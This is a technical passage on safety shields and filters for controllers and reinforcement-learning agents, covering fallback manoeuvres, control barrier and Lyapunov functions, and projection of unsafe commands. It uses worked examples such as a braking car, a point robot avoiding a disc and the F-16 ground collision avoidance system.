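A fallback that uses the wrong kind of manoeuvre can reduce progress even more. At 30 m/s, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 90 m to stop. If it accelerates sideways at the same rate instead, it moves 2 m to the side in 0.9 seconds, while travelling 27 m forward. A shield whose fallback can only brake intervenes 90 m from a narrow obstacle, even when there is room to swerve around it. A predictive filter whose model includes steering can find the swerve, but it has to solve a harder optimisation problem in every cycle.

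A short horizon has a similar effect. If the shield simulates only one second of full braking, a car travelling faster than 5 m/s is still moving when the simulation ends. The shield then cannot confirm that the car is safe, so it limits the speed to about 5 m/s even on an empty road.

If the set of known safe states is enlarged to include every state in which the car moves at 5 m/s or less and has room to stop, one second of simulated braking is enough for speeds of up to 10 m/s. Hsu and colleagues point out that model predictive shielding becomes the ideal shield described earlier when the known safe states make up the maximal safe set and the fallback controller is the best possible one.

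### Handing control back

A shield that has taken over also needs a rule for returning control. Bastani's shield repeats its test at every step and returns control as soon as a proposed action passes, so a running robot that it has slowed down does not have to stop completely.

If the car starts 11 m from the wall at 10 m/s and the nominal controller proposes to accelerate at every step, the shield first brakes for six steps, until the car is 5.9 m away at 7 m/s. One step of acceleration would now leave 5.190 m, and the car would need 5.184 m to stop, so the shield allows it. The shield rejects the next proposal and all later ones, and the car brakes to a halt 6 mm from the wall. If the brakes were 1% weaker than in the model, the car would hit the wall at about 0.7 m/s.

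Switching back and forth at the edge of the safe set, which control engineers call chatter, also makes the ride jerky. Designers of Simplex systems can avoid it with a stricter rule for returning control (reverse switching) than for taking it. But if the rule requires 2 m more than the car's stopping distance, the shield may never return control. Full braking does not change this surplus, so a car that starts braking with 1 m to spare still has only 1 m after it has stopped. If the rule instead required twice the stopping distance, the shield would return control once the car had slowed to about 3 m/s.

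Bloem and colleagues' k-stabilising shield directly limits each intervention to at most k consecutive steps, counting from the step at which a violation would otherwise become unavoidable. The limit assumes that errors are rare. If the controller makes another error during the recovery period, the shield permanently enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the safety rules but no longer limits its changes.

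Their traffic light example shows why the choice of correction matters. Besides the two rules described earlier, a third requires both lights to be red before green passes from one road to the other. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller then outputs green for both roads. The shield could keep only the farm road green or turn both lights red. If the controller next outputs green for the highway alone, a shield that kept the farm road green has to intervene again, whereas one that turned both lights red can let the output through, so its intervention lasts a single step.

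After an error, the shield cannot determine which legal output the controller should have produced. The shield designed by Bloem and colleagues therefore tracks every legal possibility and counts a second error only when a later output is inconsistent with all of them.

The k-step limit would not help the car above. Its nominal controller outputs an unsafe action at almost every step, so a k-stabilising shield with k above 1 would soon enter fail-safe mode.

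### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force uses a shield of this type in its F-16 fighters, where the nominal controller is usually a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a digital terrain map. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over and flies the manoeuvre, then returns control to the pilot. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so the known safe state at the end of the manoeuvre is a climb away from the terrain.

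The developers ranked three requirements, from highest to lowest priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Fighter pilots often fly fast and low on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system can wait to intervene because its pull-up is strong. A gentler manoeuvre would need more height, so the system would have to intervene earlier, while the pilot was still in control.

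The Air Force began fielding the system in 2014 and has credited it with saving at least ten pilots, including a trainee who lost consciousness in a hard turn in 2016.

### Learned fallbacks for rules about sequences

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) extends the fallback test to rules about sequences of events. One test environment is the video game Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine and rescues divers. One rule requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. As in the safety game, an automaton tracks the rule, here by counting steps, and the fallback must reach the surface before the 30 steps are up.

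RECREG trains one policy to collect reward and a separate backup policy, its fallback, only to minimise the probability of ever breaking the rule. Actions have random outcomes, so the shield allows an action at step t if taking it and then following the backup policy from then on would break the rule with a probability below an allowance ε_t. The designer chooses allowances that add up to no more than ε over the whole run.

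The proof is based on the last step at which the shield lets the task policy act. After that step, only the backup policy acts, so the remaining risk is below the allowance for that step. The risk of an earlier violation is at most the sum of the earlier allowances. The total risk is therefore at most ε if the backup policy meets this limit in the starting states.

A short horizon is more dangerous in RECREG than in model predictive shielding. Bastani's test requires the simulation to end in a known safe state, so a short horizon makes the shield too cautious. RECREG's practical test checks only whether a violation is likely within the horizon, so a short horizon can let unsafe actions through. For example, a car 9 m from the wall at 10 m/s hits it after 1.4 seconds of full braking, which a one-second simulation would miss. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore assume that the horizon is long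 enough to reveal every unsafe action.

RECREG performs best when it is given the true transition probabilities. In this mode, it earned more reward than ProbShield, an earlier shield that also needs these probabilities, on all four small tasks tested. Both shields met their safety targets to within sampling error.

Learning the risks is harder, as a small version of Pacman shows. The agent must collect food and has to avoid a ghost in at least 99% of runs. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

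| What RECREG knows about the game | Runs without a violation | Average reward (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| True transition probabilities | 99.7% | 0.995 |
| Probabilities estimated from experience | 98.4% | 0.063 |
| No model, only a learned estimate of risk | 89.4% | 0.912 |

With estimated probabilities, the agent stayed fairly safe but almost never got the food. Without a model, it usually got the food but missed the safety target by a wide margin. The theorem guarantees that learning eventually converges, but in this game, with 8,124 states, it had not converged by the end of training.

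For Seaquest itself, RECREG simulates possible futures with a neural network that has learned how the game behaves. Under the 30-step rule, the shield cut violations from about 18 to 2.5 per 10,000 steps. The average score was 2,700 with the shield and 2,440 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. In three robot-navigation tasks, violations also fell sharply, but the reward fell by between a fifth and three fifths.

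The guarantee does not cover these larger experiments, so the reduction in violations is an experimental result. The experiments allow a 1% risk at every step, and a Seaquest game can last 27,000 steps, so the allowed risks add up to far more than 100%.

Simulating at every step also takes time. On the small tasks, RECREG ran at 2,000 or more steps per second when it could look up the risk in a table, but at 27 to 90 when it estimated the risk from 10,000 simulated futures per decision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports that shielding every step takes most of the training time.

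## Lyapunov and barrier functions as tests on a command

A simulation-based shield simulates many steps ahead in every cycle. For some systems, the designer can do this work beforehand by finding a suitable function of the state. The shield then only checks how fast the proposed command would make that function rise or fall. If the rate stays within a limit at every moment, the system stays safe indefinitely. The function can be a control Lyapunov function, which certifies progress to a goal, or a control barrier function, which certifies safety.

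### Control Lyapunov functions

A control Lyapunov function V is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. (It is unrelated to the value function V of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.) In every state, some command must make it shrink fast enough that

dV/dt ≤ −cV,

where c is a positive constant. V behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction, which drains away until the pendulum hangs still.

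To prove this, suppose the controller always picks a command that satisfies the inequality. The product e^(ct)·V changes at the rate e^(ct)·(dV/dt + cV), which is never positive, so the product never exceeds its starting value V(0). So V(t) ≤ V(0)·e^(−ct), and the system approaches the goal.

A level set of V contains every state in which V is at most some number k. Since V never rises, a system that starts in a level set stays there. Hsu and colleagues note that a level set is a safe set if it contains no failure states.

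Suppose the car's goal is to stop 1 m from the wall, and let e = d − 1 be the distance still to go. A suitable function is V = e² + (e − v)². Setting the acceleration to 2(e − v) gives dV/dt = −2V, which satisfies the inequality with c = 2. The largest level set without a collision is V ≤ 1, which includes only states in which the car is within 2 m of the wall. A car parked 12 m away is safe, but V cannot be used to certify this, because the car has V = 242 and the level set V ≤ 242 also contains collisions.

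The inequality also forces a car parked 1.5 m from the wall to accelerate toward it at 1 m/s² or more, although staying put would be safe. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call the Lyapunov approach overly restrictive as a safety test because it also keeps the system inside every smaller level set. They classify convergence to a goal as a liveness property and staying inside a set as a safety property.

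### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h is non-negative exactly on the safe set. In every state of that set, some command must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The proof mirrors the previous one. The product e^(αt)·h changes at the rate e^(αt)·(dh/dt + αh), which is never negative, so h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt). If h starts at zero or above, it stays there.

Deep inside the safe set, h is large and is allowed to fall quickly. Near the boundary it is allowed to fall only slowly, and on the boundary it is not allowed to fall at all. The system can therefore approach the boundary but not cross it. This limit on h does not push the system toward a goal.

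The condition on the boundary dates from the 1940s, when Mitio Nagumo proved that a system stays in a set if h never decreases at the set's edge. Later methods required that h never decrease anywhere in the set. For the car, a suitable h is the value function found earlier, d − v²/(2b), which decreases whenever a moving car brakes less than fully. The stricter rule would therefore make every moving car brake fully, even a kilometre from the wall. The term −αh, which Ames and collaborators introduced in the 2010s, lets h decrease inside the set.

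Any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 can replace the constant multiple αh. Ames and colleagues report that if some controller can keep the system inside a safe set that is bounded, includes its boundary and has a smooth edge, then the inequality holds throughout the set for some choice of this function.

If a gust or a modelling error pushes the system out of the safe set, h becomes negative, and the same inequality requires it to rise back toward zero. This works only if the actuators are strong enough. When the car is 9 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, h = −1, and full braking can only keep h at that value until the car hits the wall.

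The test takes little computation because, in most mechanical systems, the rate of change of h is the sum of a term that does not depend on the command and a term proportional to it. For a single command, the inequality becomes an upper or lower limit, so the shield compares two numbers. With several commands, the shield must also choose among the allowed combinations, usually by the optimisation described in the next section.

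### How early the shield intervenes

Under an acceleration a, the car's h changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b), so the barrier condition is −v(1 + a/b) ≥ −αh. Dividing by −v and rearranging gives the highest acceleration the shield allows:

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

At 12 m from the wall and 10 m/s, with b = 5 m/s², the car has 2 m to spare, so h = 2. The limit is then α − 5 in m/s², with α measured per second.

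| α | Highest acceleration allowed at 12 m and 10 m/s | Distance at which a car coasting at 10 m/s must start to brake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 m/s² | 20 m |
| 5 | 0 m/s² | 12 m |
| 10 | +5 m/s² | 11 m |

The last column follows from setting a = 0. A car may coast as long as

d ≥ v²/(2b) + v/α,

which is its stopping distance plus the distance it covers in 1/α seconds. The quantity 1/α therefore acts like the reaction time in a driving manual. All three shields protect the same safe set, and in all three cases the car could still stop from 10 m away. A small α makes the shield intervene early and gently, while a large α leaves the nominal controller alone for longer and then requires harder braking.

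A larger α makes the shield more permissive, but the proof assumes that the shield can adjust the command continuously. If it runs only at intervals, a very large α can let the car crash. Suppose α = 10 and the shield runs ten times a second. At 12 m and 10 m/s, it lets the car accelerate at 5 m/s². After 0.1 s, the car is 10.975 m from the wall at 10.5 m/s and needs 11.025 m to stop. Even with full braking from then on, it hits the wall at about 0.7 m/s. A continuously running shield would have cut the acceleration in time to prevent the crash.

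The designer can keep α well below the number of cycles per second, or use a version of the test for discrete steps. That version predicts the next state and requires h there to be at least (1 − αΔt) times its present value, where Δt is the length of a cycle in seconds. When αΔt = 1, it only checks that the next state is in the safe set, as the one-step shield in the first section did.

### Building a barrier function

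The inequality is useful only if the designer can find an h for which a valid command always exists. Ames and colleagues construct one from a fallback manoeuvre, such as swerving or braking hard. They define h as the smallest margin that would occur if the system carried out this manoeuvre from its present state. Under mild conditions, h is a valid barrier function and the manoeuvre itself satisfies the inequality everywhere in the safe set, so the shield always has a command the actuators can deliver.

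If the manoeuvre is full braking and the margin is the distance to the wall, this gives h = d − v²/(2b). The same calculation with the best possible manoeuvre gives the Hamilton-Jacobi value function. A weaker manoeuvre gives a smaller safe set, as it does for a simulation-based shield.

When h has no formula, a program can compute it by simulating the manoeuvre. But the barrier inequality also requires the gradient of h, the rate at which h changes with each state variable. Estimating the gradient takes more simulations as the number of variables grows.

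Another approach searches for the barrier function h among polynomials. A sum of squares can never be negative, so a solver can prove that a polynomial is non-negative everywhere by writing it as a sum of squares. The designer states the requirements on h as conditions that certain polynomials be sums of squares. Some of the unknowns multiply each other, which standard solvers cannot handle, so the program alternates between two groups of unknowns, fixing one and solving for the other. Researchers have used this approach to find barrier functions for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. The resulting safe set may be smaller than the largest possible one.

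### Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning

Theodore Perkins and Andrew Barto brought Lyapunov functions into reinforcement learning in 2002. Two later papers shaped early work on safe learning. One used data to enlarge a certified region, and the other limited expected cost.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that starts with an approximate model of the system, a Lyapunov function and a controller that works near the goal. The algorithm corrects the model with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction an error bar, narrow near measured points and wide elsewhere.

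For each state, the algorithm computes the highest value that V could plausibly take at the next step. If that value is below the current one throughout a level set, the controller will, with high probability, bring the system to the goal from anywhere in that set. A computer can check only finitely many states, so the algorithm checks a grid of points and requires V to fall by an extra margin. This margin is large enough to cover any difference in the change in V between neighbouring points.

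The algorithm then tries the action with the most uncertain outcome among those that keep the system inside the certified region. The measurement narrows the error bars, and the algorithm updates the controller and searches for a larger level set that passes the test. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) described an earlier version with a fixed controller.

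The 2017 experiment used a simulated pendulum balanced upright, with a motor too weak to recover it from large angles. The initial model had too little mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown but still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum had never fallen. To learn from fewer measurements, the researchers used narrower error bars than their theorem requires, so the stated confidence applied to each state separately, not to the whole region at once. The grid also makes the method hard to apply to systems with many variables.

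*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) uses a constrained Markov decision process, an MDP in which each state x also has a nonnegative safety cost q(x) and the expected total cost of a run may not exceed a budget Q. This is difficult because the budget applies to the whole run, while the agent has to choose one action at a time.

Their Lyapunov function L assigns each state an upper limit on the expected cost still to come. L is zero when the run ends, is at most Q in the starting state and satisfies

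L(x) ≥ q(x) + E[L(x′)],

where x′ is the next state and E averages over the policy's choice of action and the random outcome. Any policy that satisfies the inequality in every state stays within the budget. At each step, the expected value of L falls by at least the expected cost of that step. Since L cannot fall below zero, the expected costs add up to no more than its starting value, which is at most Q.

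The method needs a baseline policy that already meets the budget. It sets L to the baseline's expected future cost plus an allowance for each remaining step. Suppose the budget is 5, the baseline's expected cost is 1, and a run lasts 40 steps on average. Spreading the unused budget of 4 evenly allows an extra expected cost of 0.1 per step. The admitted policies may use this allowance to take shortcuts, or choose at random between a risky action and a safe one. The algorithm picks the admitted policy that looks best for the task, makes it the new baseline and repeats. Chow and colleagues prove that every policy in this sequence meets the budget and performs at least as well as the previous one. The sequence can still stop before reaching the best policy within the budget.

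They tested the method on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent had to reach a destination quickly, and each pass through an obstacle counted as 1 toward a limit of 5. When the agent knew the transition probabilities, the method stayed within the limit at every obstacle density and performed well. Four more cautious methods also stayed within the limit but hardly improved on the baseline. Methods that used an adjustable penalty for passing through obstacles performed nearly as well as possible in most settings but began to exceed the limit as obstacles became denser.

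The guarantee limits the average cost over runs. With a budget of 5, a policy may cross no obstacles in half of its runs and ten in each of the others. If a crash costs 1 and ends the run, and nothing else has a cost, the expected cost equals the probability of a crash, so a budget of 0.01 permits an average of one crash per hundred runs. Only a budget of zero rules out a crash in any given run, and it does so by forbidding every action that might lead to one, as a classic shield does.

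Both papers are now mainly of historical importance. Chow and colleagues later extended their method to continuous commands, and *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists later Lyapunov-based work, including work on cooling data centres. More recent shields such as RECREG limit the probability of any violation during a run. In 2026, Goodall and Belardinelli also combined Gaussian process models with a learned backup policy so that the agent can explore while a shield checks its actions.

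### When the command acts only on later derivatives

A designer might choose the distance itself as the barrier function, h = d. Its rate of change is −v, which does not depend on the acceleration, so the inequality dh/dt ≥ −αh becomes v ≤ αd. The present command cannot affect whether this holds. The relative degree is the number of times one must differentiate h before the command appears. It is two for any limit on position when the command is a force or an acceleration. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) gives the example of a car that must keep a minimum gap to the car in front.

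A high-order barrier function handles this by applying the barrier condition twice. For the car, define

ψ = dh/dt + α₁h = α₁d − v

and require dψ/dt ≥ −α₂ψ. By the earlier proof, ψ then stays non-negative. But ψ ≥ 0 is the ordinary barrier condition for h, so h stays non-negative too. Since the derivative of ψ contains the acceleration, the shield obtains a limit on the command:

a ≤ α₁α₂d − (α₁ + α₂)v.

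For a higher relative degree, the designer repeats the step until the command appears. Ames and colleagues describe a two-legged robot that used this method to walk across stepping stones in simulation. The barrier functions kept its swinging foot inside one circle and outside another so that it landed on the next stone. The relative degree was two because the motors affect the foot's position only through its acceleration.

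The guarantee covers only starting states in which both h and ψ are non-negative. A car closing on the wall faster than α₁d is outside this region, even if it could still stop. The coefficient of the command can also be zero in some states. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives an example in which the command's effect on the second derivative is proportional to one of the state variables. Where that variable is zero, the command has no effect on the second derivative either, and the construction fails.

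### When the actuators are too weak

The high-order condition for the car does not account for the strength of the brakes. With α₁ = α₂ = 1, a car 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s has to brake at 8 m/s² or more. Its brakes deliver 5 m/s², so the shield has no valid command, although the car could stop in 10 m.

Raising α₂ to 2.5 solves the problem in this state, because the condition then requires braking at exactly 5 m/s². But at 10 m from the wall and 10 m/s, ψ = 0, and because α₂ multiplies ψ, the required braking is 10 m/s² for every value of α₂.

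The designer has to change α₁ instead. Wherever ψ is non-negative, the condition never requires more braking than α₁v, so if the car never exceeds 10 m/s, setting α₁ = 0.5 keeps the required braking within the brakes' limits. This makes the safe set smaller, since a car at 10 m/s must now stay at least 20 m from the wall, twice its stopping distance. The function h = d − v²/(2b) avoids this loss because its formula includes the strength of the brakes.

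*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies such conflicts when several safety requirements apply at once. In its example, an object moves along a line and the command can accelerate it by at most 2 units in either direction. One of the five requirements is that position plus velocity plus 1 must not be negative. At position 2 and velocity −2.8, the object meets all five, but the barrier condition for the one above requires an acceleration of at least 2.6, which exceeds the limit of 2.

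They resolve the conflict by halving α₁ for the two position limits, which shrinks the safe set so that it excludes the problem state. They then prove that a valid command exists everywhere in the new set if the constants in the final conditions all share one value of at least 7/19, or about 0.37.

They also give a more general test that separates conflicts a designer can fix by raising these final constants from those that require a redesign. For linear systems whose safe set is a bounded region with flat faces, checking the corners is enough. If some corner has no valid command and the constant drops out of the condition there, as α₂ did for the car, no value of it will help.

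They also tested a shield on a detailed aircraft simulation with limits on roll rate, sideslip and sideways load, and only two control surfaces to enforce them. An earlier type of shield that enforced the first two limits let the sideways load reach 0.00975 g, above the 0.008 g limit. The new shield kept all three within their limits. This result is experimental because the proofs apply to a simplified linear model of the aircraft.

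Two other papers deal with detecting the problem while the system runs. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) computes the gap between the lowest and highest commands that satisfy every condition, allowing for disturbances. A negative gap means no valid command exists, and the size of a positive gap measures how much freedom remains. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) stresses that a shield must distinguish weak actuators from a numerical failure in its solver. In the second case, a valid command exists that a better algorithm could find.

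### When hidden states diverge

A barrier function can stay positive while another part of the system runs out of control. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, demonstrate this with three state variables. The command sets the rate of change of x₂, and x₂ is the rate of change of x₁. The third variable changes at the rate

dx₃/dt = 3x₁ + x₂ + ax₃,

where a is now a fixed property of the system and not an acceleration. The safety requirement is x₁ ≥ 0, and the shield uses a high-order barrier function with α₁ = 2 and α₂ = 3. Neither h nor its rate of change involves x₃, so x₃ is hidden from the shield.

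The shield keeps both x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ non-negative. Their sum, 3x₁ + x₂, is therefore non-negative, so x₃ changes at a rate of at least ax₃. If a = 1 and x₃ is positive, x₃ grows at least as fast as e^t. Starting from 1, it exceeds 20,000 within ten seconds. The nominal controller prevents this growth by making 3x₁ + x₂ negative for a while, which the shield does not allow. In the simulation with a = 1, the unshielded system settled at its target, while the shielded one kept x₁ non-negative as x₃ diverged. With a = −1, x₃ settled with or without the shield.

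Choi and colleagues propose "minimum-phase conditions" for ruling out such behaviour, adapting a term from classical control theory. The conditions require that the hidden states settle, or that some controller can make them settle, while the barrier inequality holds. In linear systems with a single command, the hidden states must settle on their own. By adding a second command that acted directly on x₃, Choi and colleagues could keep x₃ bounded even with a = 1.

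They also simulated a cart with a pole balanced on it, where the shield had to keep the pole within 60 degrees of upright. It did, but the cart drifted away. A controller designed to steady the cart failed with α₁ = α₂ = 2 and succeeded when both were 10. The hidden state combines the motion of the cart and the pole, and the controller can steer it only through the pole's angle, so the pole has to react quickly. Choosing α only to make the shield intervene gently can therefore destabilise a part of the system that the barrier function leaves out. The theory also assumes that commands can be arbitrarily large, and Choi and colleagues note that actuator limits can make hidden states harder to stabilise.

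A shielded system can still diverge when the relative degree equals the number of state variables, which leaves no hidden states. Lawan, Carrasco and Su (2026), in *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)*, analyse an example with two flexibly connected masses. The system is stable under the nominal controller alone and under the shield's corrections alone, but its motion grows without limit when control keeps switching between the two.

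A single Lyapunov function that decreases under both would rule this out. For linear systems with one safety requirement and no hidden states, Lawan and colleagues give an exact test for whether such a quadratic function exists. They also construct a nominal controller that the shield never has to override, although large values of α can make its commands very aggressive.

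## Choosing the corrective command by projection

When a shield rejects a command, it must send the system a different one. In the first section, a car was 10.99 m from the wall and moving at 10.2 m/s when its controller proposed to accelerate at 2 m/s². Braking at anywhere from about 2.1 to 5 m/s² would have left enough room to stop. All of these levels preserve the safety guarantee, so the shield can choose among them based on what helps the task.

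### Three replacement rules

The simplest rule is to switch to the fallback controller, which brakes at 5 m/s². The shield can also pick another allowed command, either at random or by the agent's ranking. Picking at random from the car's allowed range would give braking of about 3.5 m/s² on average. Projection selects the allowed command nearest to the proposal, which here is braking at 2.1 m/s².

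*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) argues that a replacement command can differ so much from the one the agent proposed that the agent fails at its task. Projection reduces this risk, but it needs a description of the allowed commands in a form that an optimiser can search, whereas switching needs only the fallback.

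Borquez and colleagues describe any such rule by its projection set and projection operator. The set contains the commands the shield may send in the current state, and the operator scores how far each is from the proposed command. The shield sends the command with the lowest score. Safety depends only on the set, so the designer can choose the operator freely. Switching to the fallback is the special case in which the set contains only the fallback command.

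Many learned policies output a probability for each of a few actions instead of a single command, and distances between actions such as "turn left" and "brake" may mean nothing. The shield can then set the probability of every unsafe action to zero and divide the others by their sum:

π′(a) = π(a) / (total probability of the allowed actions).

Suppose a policy accelerates with probability 60%, coasts with 25%, brakes gently with 10% and brakes fully with 5%. If only the two braking actions are safe, the shield rescales their probabilities to 67% and 33%, so gentle braking remains twice as likely as full braking. A shield that replaced every unsafe choice with full braking would brake fully 90% of the time.

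Rescaling is also a kind of projection. Among all distributions over the allowed actions, it gives the one closest to the original policy by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Rescaling fails if the policy gives every allowed action zero probability, so the shield needs a fallback for that case. It is also hard to apply to continuous commands, because the set of safe commands often has a complicated shape.

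### The nearest command under one limit

A barrier function usually produces a linear limit on the command u, p·u ≥ q. The command is a list of numbers, p and q depend on the current state, and p·u is the sum of the products of matching entries. When u has two entries, the allowed commands lie on one side of a straight line.

If the proposal u_nom satisfies the limit, the shield sends it unchanged. Otherwise the nearest allowed command lies on the line, and the shortest path to it runs at right angles to the line, which is the direction of p. The answer therefore has the form u_nom + λp for some number λ. Substituting this into p·u = q gives λ = (q − p·u_nom)/‖p‖². One formula covers both cases:

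u = u_nom + λp, with λ = max(0, q − p·u_nom)/‖p‖².

As an example, take a robot that is small enough to treat as a point and sets its own velocity, so that dx/dt = u. It must stay outside a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. A suitable barrier function is h = ‖x‖² − 1, which changes at the rate 2x·u. With α = 1, the barrier condition is

2x·u ≥ −(‖x‖² − 1).

At x = (−2, 0) this becomes −4u₁ ≥ −3, so p = (−4, 0) and q = −3. Suppose the nominal controller outputs (2, 1), which would move the robot toward the disc at speed 2 and sideways at speed 1. Then p·u_nom is −8, which is 5 below q. The formula adds 5/16 of p, or (−1.25, 0), and the shield sends (0.75, 1). The robot approaches more slowly but keeps all of its sideways speed, which helps it get around the disc, whereas a fallback that stopped the robot would eliminate both motions.

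### Several limits at once

Correcting a command to meet one limit can make it violate another. Suppose the robot at (−2, 0) is also touching a straight wall that runs diagonally up and to the right, so that u₂ may not exceed u₁. The proposal (2, 1) respects the wall, but the corrected command (0.75, 1) would drive the robot into it. Projecting the corrected command onto the wall's limit gives (0.875, 0.875), which moves the robot toward the disc too fast.

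The shield therefore has to consider all the limits together. It solves a quadratic programme, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear limits:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to pᵢ·u ≥ qᵢ for every limit i.

For the robot, the answer is (0.75, 0.75). Actuator strength usually adds further linear limits. If any command satisfies all the limits, exactly one is nearest to the proposal, and standard solvers find it quickly. If the limits conflict, the programme has no solution, and the shield needs another rule.

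### What counts as near

Which safe command is nearest depends on how the designer measures distance. Suppose a shield can change both a car's acceleration and its steering angle. Expressing the angle in degrees instead of radians multiplies its squared change by about 3,300, so a shield that steered around an obstacle before may brake instead.

Designers use weights to control how much the shield changes each command. With two commands, the shield can minimise w₁ times the squared change in u₁ plus w₂ times the squared change in u₂. A larger weight on one command makes the shield change that command less and the other more.

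If the point robot is at (−1, −1), the barrier condition requires u₁ + u₂ ≤ 0.5. Suppose the controller proposes (1, 1), which points straight at the centre of the disc. With equal weights, the shield sends (0.25, 0.25), and the robot continues toward the centre at a quarter of the speed. If w₁ is four times w₂, the shield sends (0.7, −0.2), which moves the robot around the disc. Both commands are equally close to the limit, but only the weighted one makes much progress past the disc.

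Weights can also simplify the computation. The aircraft shield of Mousavi and colleagues has an upper and a lower limit for each of its three quantities, but these six limits act on the aileron and rudder commands in only two directions. Mousavi and colleagues choose the weights so that the two directions are perpendicular under the weighted distance. The shield can then clip two numbers to their allowed ranges instead of solving a quadratic programme. They prove that, with more than one direction, only such weights make clipping exact in every case. Using these weights leaves the designer less freedom to decide which control surface the shield should disturb. If the limits conflict, no choice of weights can resolve the conflict.

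### Smoothness and chattering

Borquez and colleagues designed three filters around the Hamilton-Jacobi value function V, which is zero on the edge of the maximal safe set. All three minimise the squared distance to the proposal, so they differ only in their projection sets:

- The least restrictive filter allows every command while V is positive, and only the fallback command when V is zero.
- The smooth least restrictive filter also allows every command while V is positive. When V is zero, it allows all commands that keep V at zero.
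- The smooth blending filter always requires dV/dt ≥ −γV, which is the barrier inequality with V as the barrier function and γ in place of α.

The table shows the difference for the point robot, with h in place of V, γ set to 1 and an assumed fallback that retreats from the disc at speed 2. The proposal is always (2, 1).

| Filter | Command at (−2, 0) | Command at the disc's edge, (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
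| Least restrictive | (2, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| Smooth least restrictive | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Smooth blending | (0.75, 1) | (0, 1) |

In the example of the car and the wall, the first two filters are identical because full braking is the only command that keeps a moving car's V at zero. The smoother version helps only when the system has several commands, such as steering and braking.

Chattering occurs because the least restrictive filter's output jumps at the edge of the safe set. If the filter runs ten times a second, the robot at the disc's edge retreats by 0.2 m in one cycle. The proposal (2, 1) is then safe again, so the robot moves back to the edge in the next cycle and the filter intervenes again. The robot reverses direction every tenth of a second as long as the controller keeps commanding motion toward the disc. Fallbacks from Hamilton-Jacobi analysis make the chattering worse because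 they typically use the actuators at full strength.

The smooth least restrictive filter makes a smaller jump, from 2 to 0 in the direction of the disc, but it can still produce jerky commands if the proposals are far from the safe ones. The blending filter avoids the jump by tightening its limit gradually. It limits the robot's approach speed to 0.75 at a distance of 2 from the centre, 0.42 at 1.5, 0.10 at 1.1, and 0 at the edge.

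Borquez and colleagues compared the filters on a simulated blimp flying among spherical obstacles in wind. The nominal controller steered the blimp toward the goal without accounting for the obstacles.

| Filter | Smoothness | Computing time | Closest approach to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | Worst, with high energy use | Shortest, since it only looks up the fallback | Slight overlap |
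| Smooth least restrictive | Better | Longer, with an optimisation at the edge of the safe set | Slight overlap |
| Smooth blending | No sudden switches | Longer, with an optimisation at every step | No contact |

The overlaps occurred because the grid and the time steps were finite, so the filters switched only after V had fallen slightly below zero. When Borquez and colleagues tested the filters on a small wheeled robot, they made the two switching filters intervene at V = 0.05 instead, and the robot hit nothing. The least restrictive filter made the robot turn as sharply as it could, which led to a high combined total for distance and effort. The smooth version reduced this total. The blending filter took longest to compute, but not long enough to affect the robot's operation.

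The blending filter's performance depended heavily on γ. With γ = 0.75, the blimp took a winding, inefficient route far from the obstacles, while with γ = 4 it passed close to them. Borquez and colleagues recommend blending with a high γ. Their proof covers every non-negative γ but assumes that the filter adjusts the command continuously. A shield that runs at intervals can fail if this constant is too high, as happened with the car at α = 10 in the previous section.

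Both smooth filters also need the gradient of V, which does not exist everywhere. If a car is heading for the exact middle of an obstacle, a hard left turn and a hard right turn may be equally good, and V has a kink at that state. Borquez and colleagues used the gradient on one side of the kink. In their simulation, the car passed the obstacle safely whichever side they used.

### A learned safety layer

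The projection formula requires p and q, which a designer normally derives from a model. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) learn them from data. The safety signal c is a measured quantity that must not exceed a limit C, such as a temperature in a data centre. A small neural network takes the current state and outputs a list g of estimates of how strongly each command will change the signal by the next step. The predicted signal is c + g·u. Requiring it to be at most C gives a linear limit with p = −g and q = c − C, so the formula applies directly. This "safety layer" takes about three lines of code and can be attached to the end of a policy network.

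When there are several signals, the layer computes λ for each one separately and applies only the correction with the largest λ. This is exact if at most one limit affects the answer. For the robot caught between the disc and the diagonal wall, the layer would output (0.75, 1) and drive the robot into the wall. Dalal and colleagues report that corners caused no problems in their tests. They also suggest combining several distances into one signal by taking the smallest distance.

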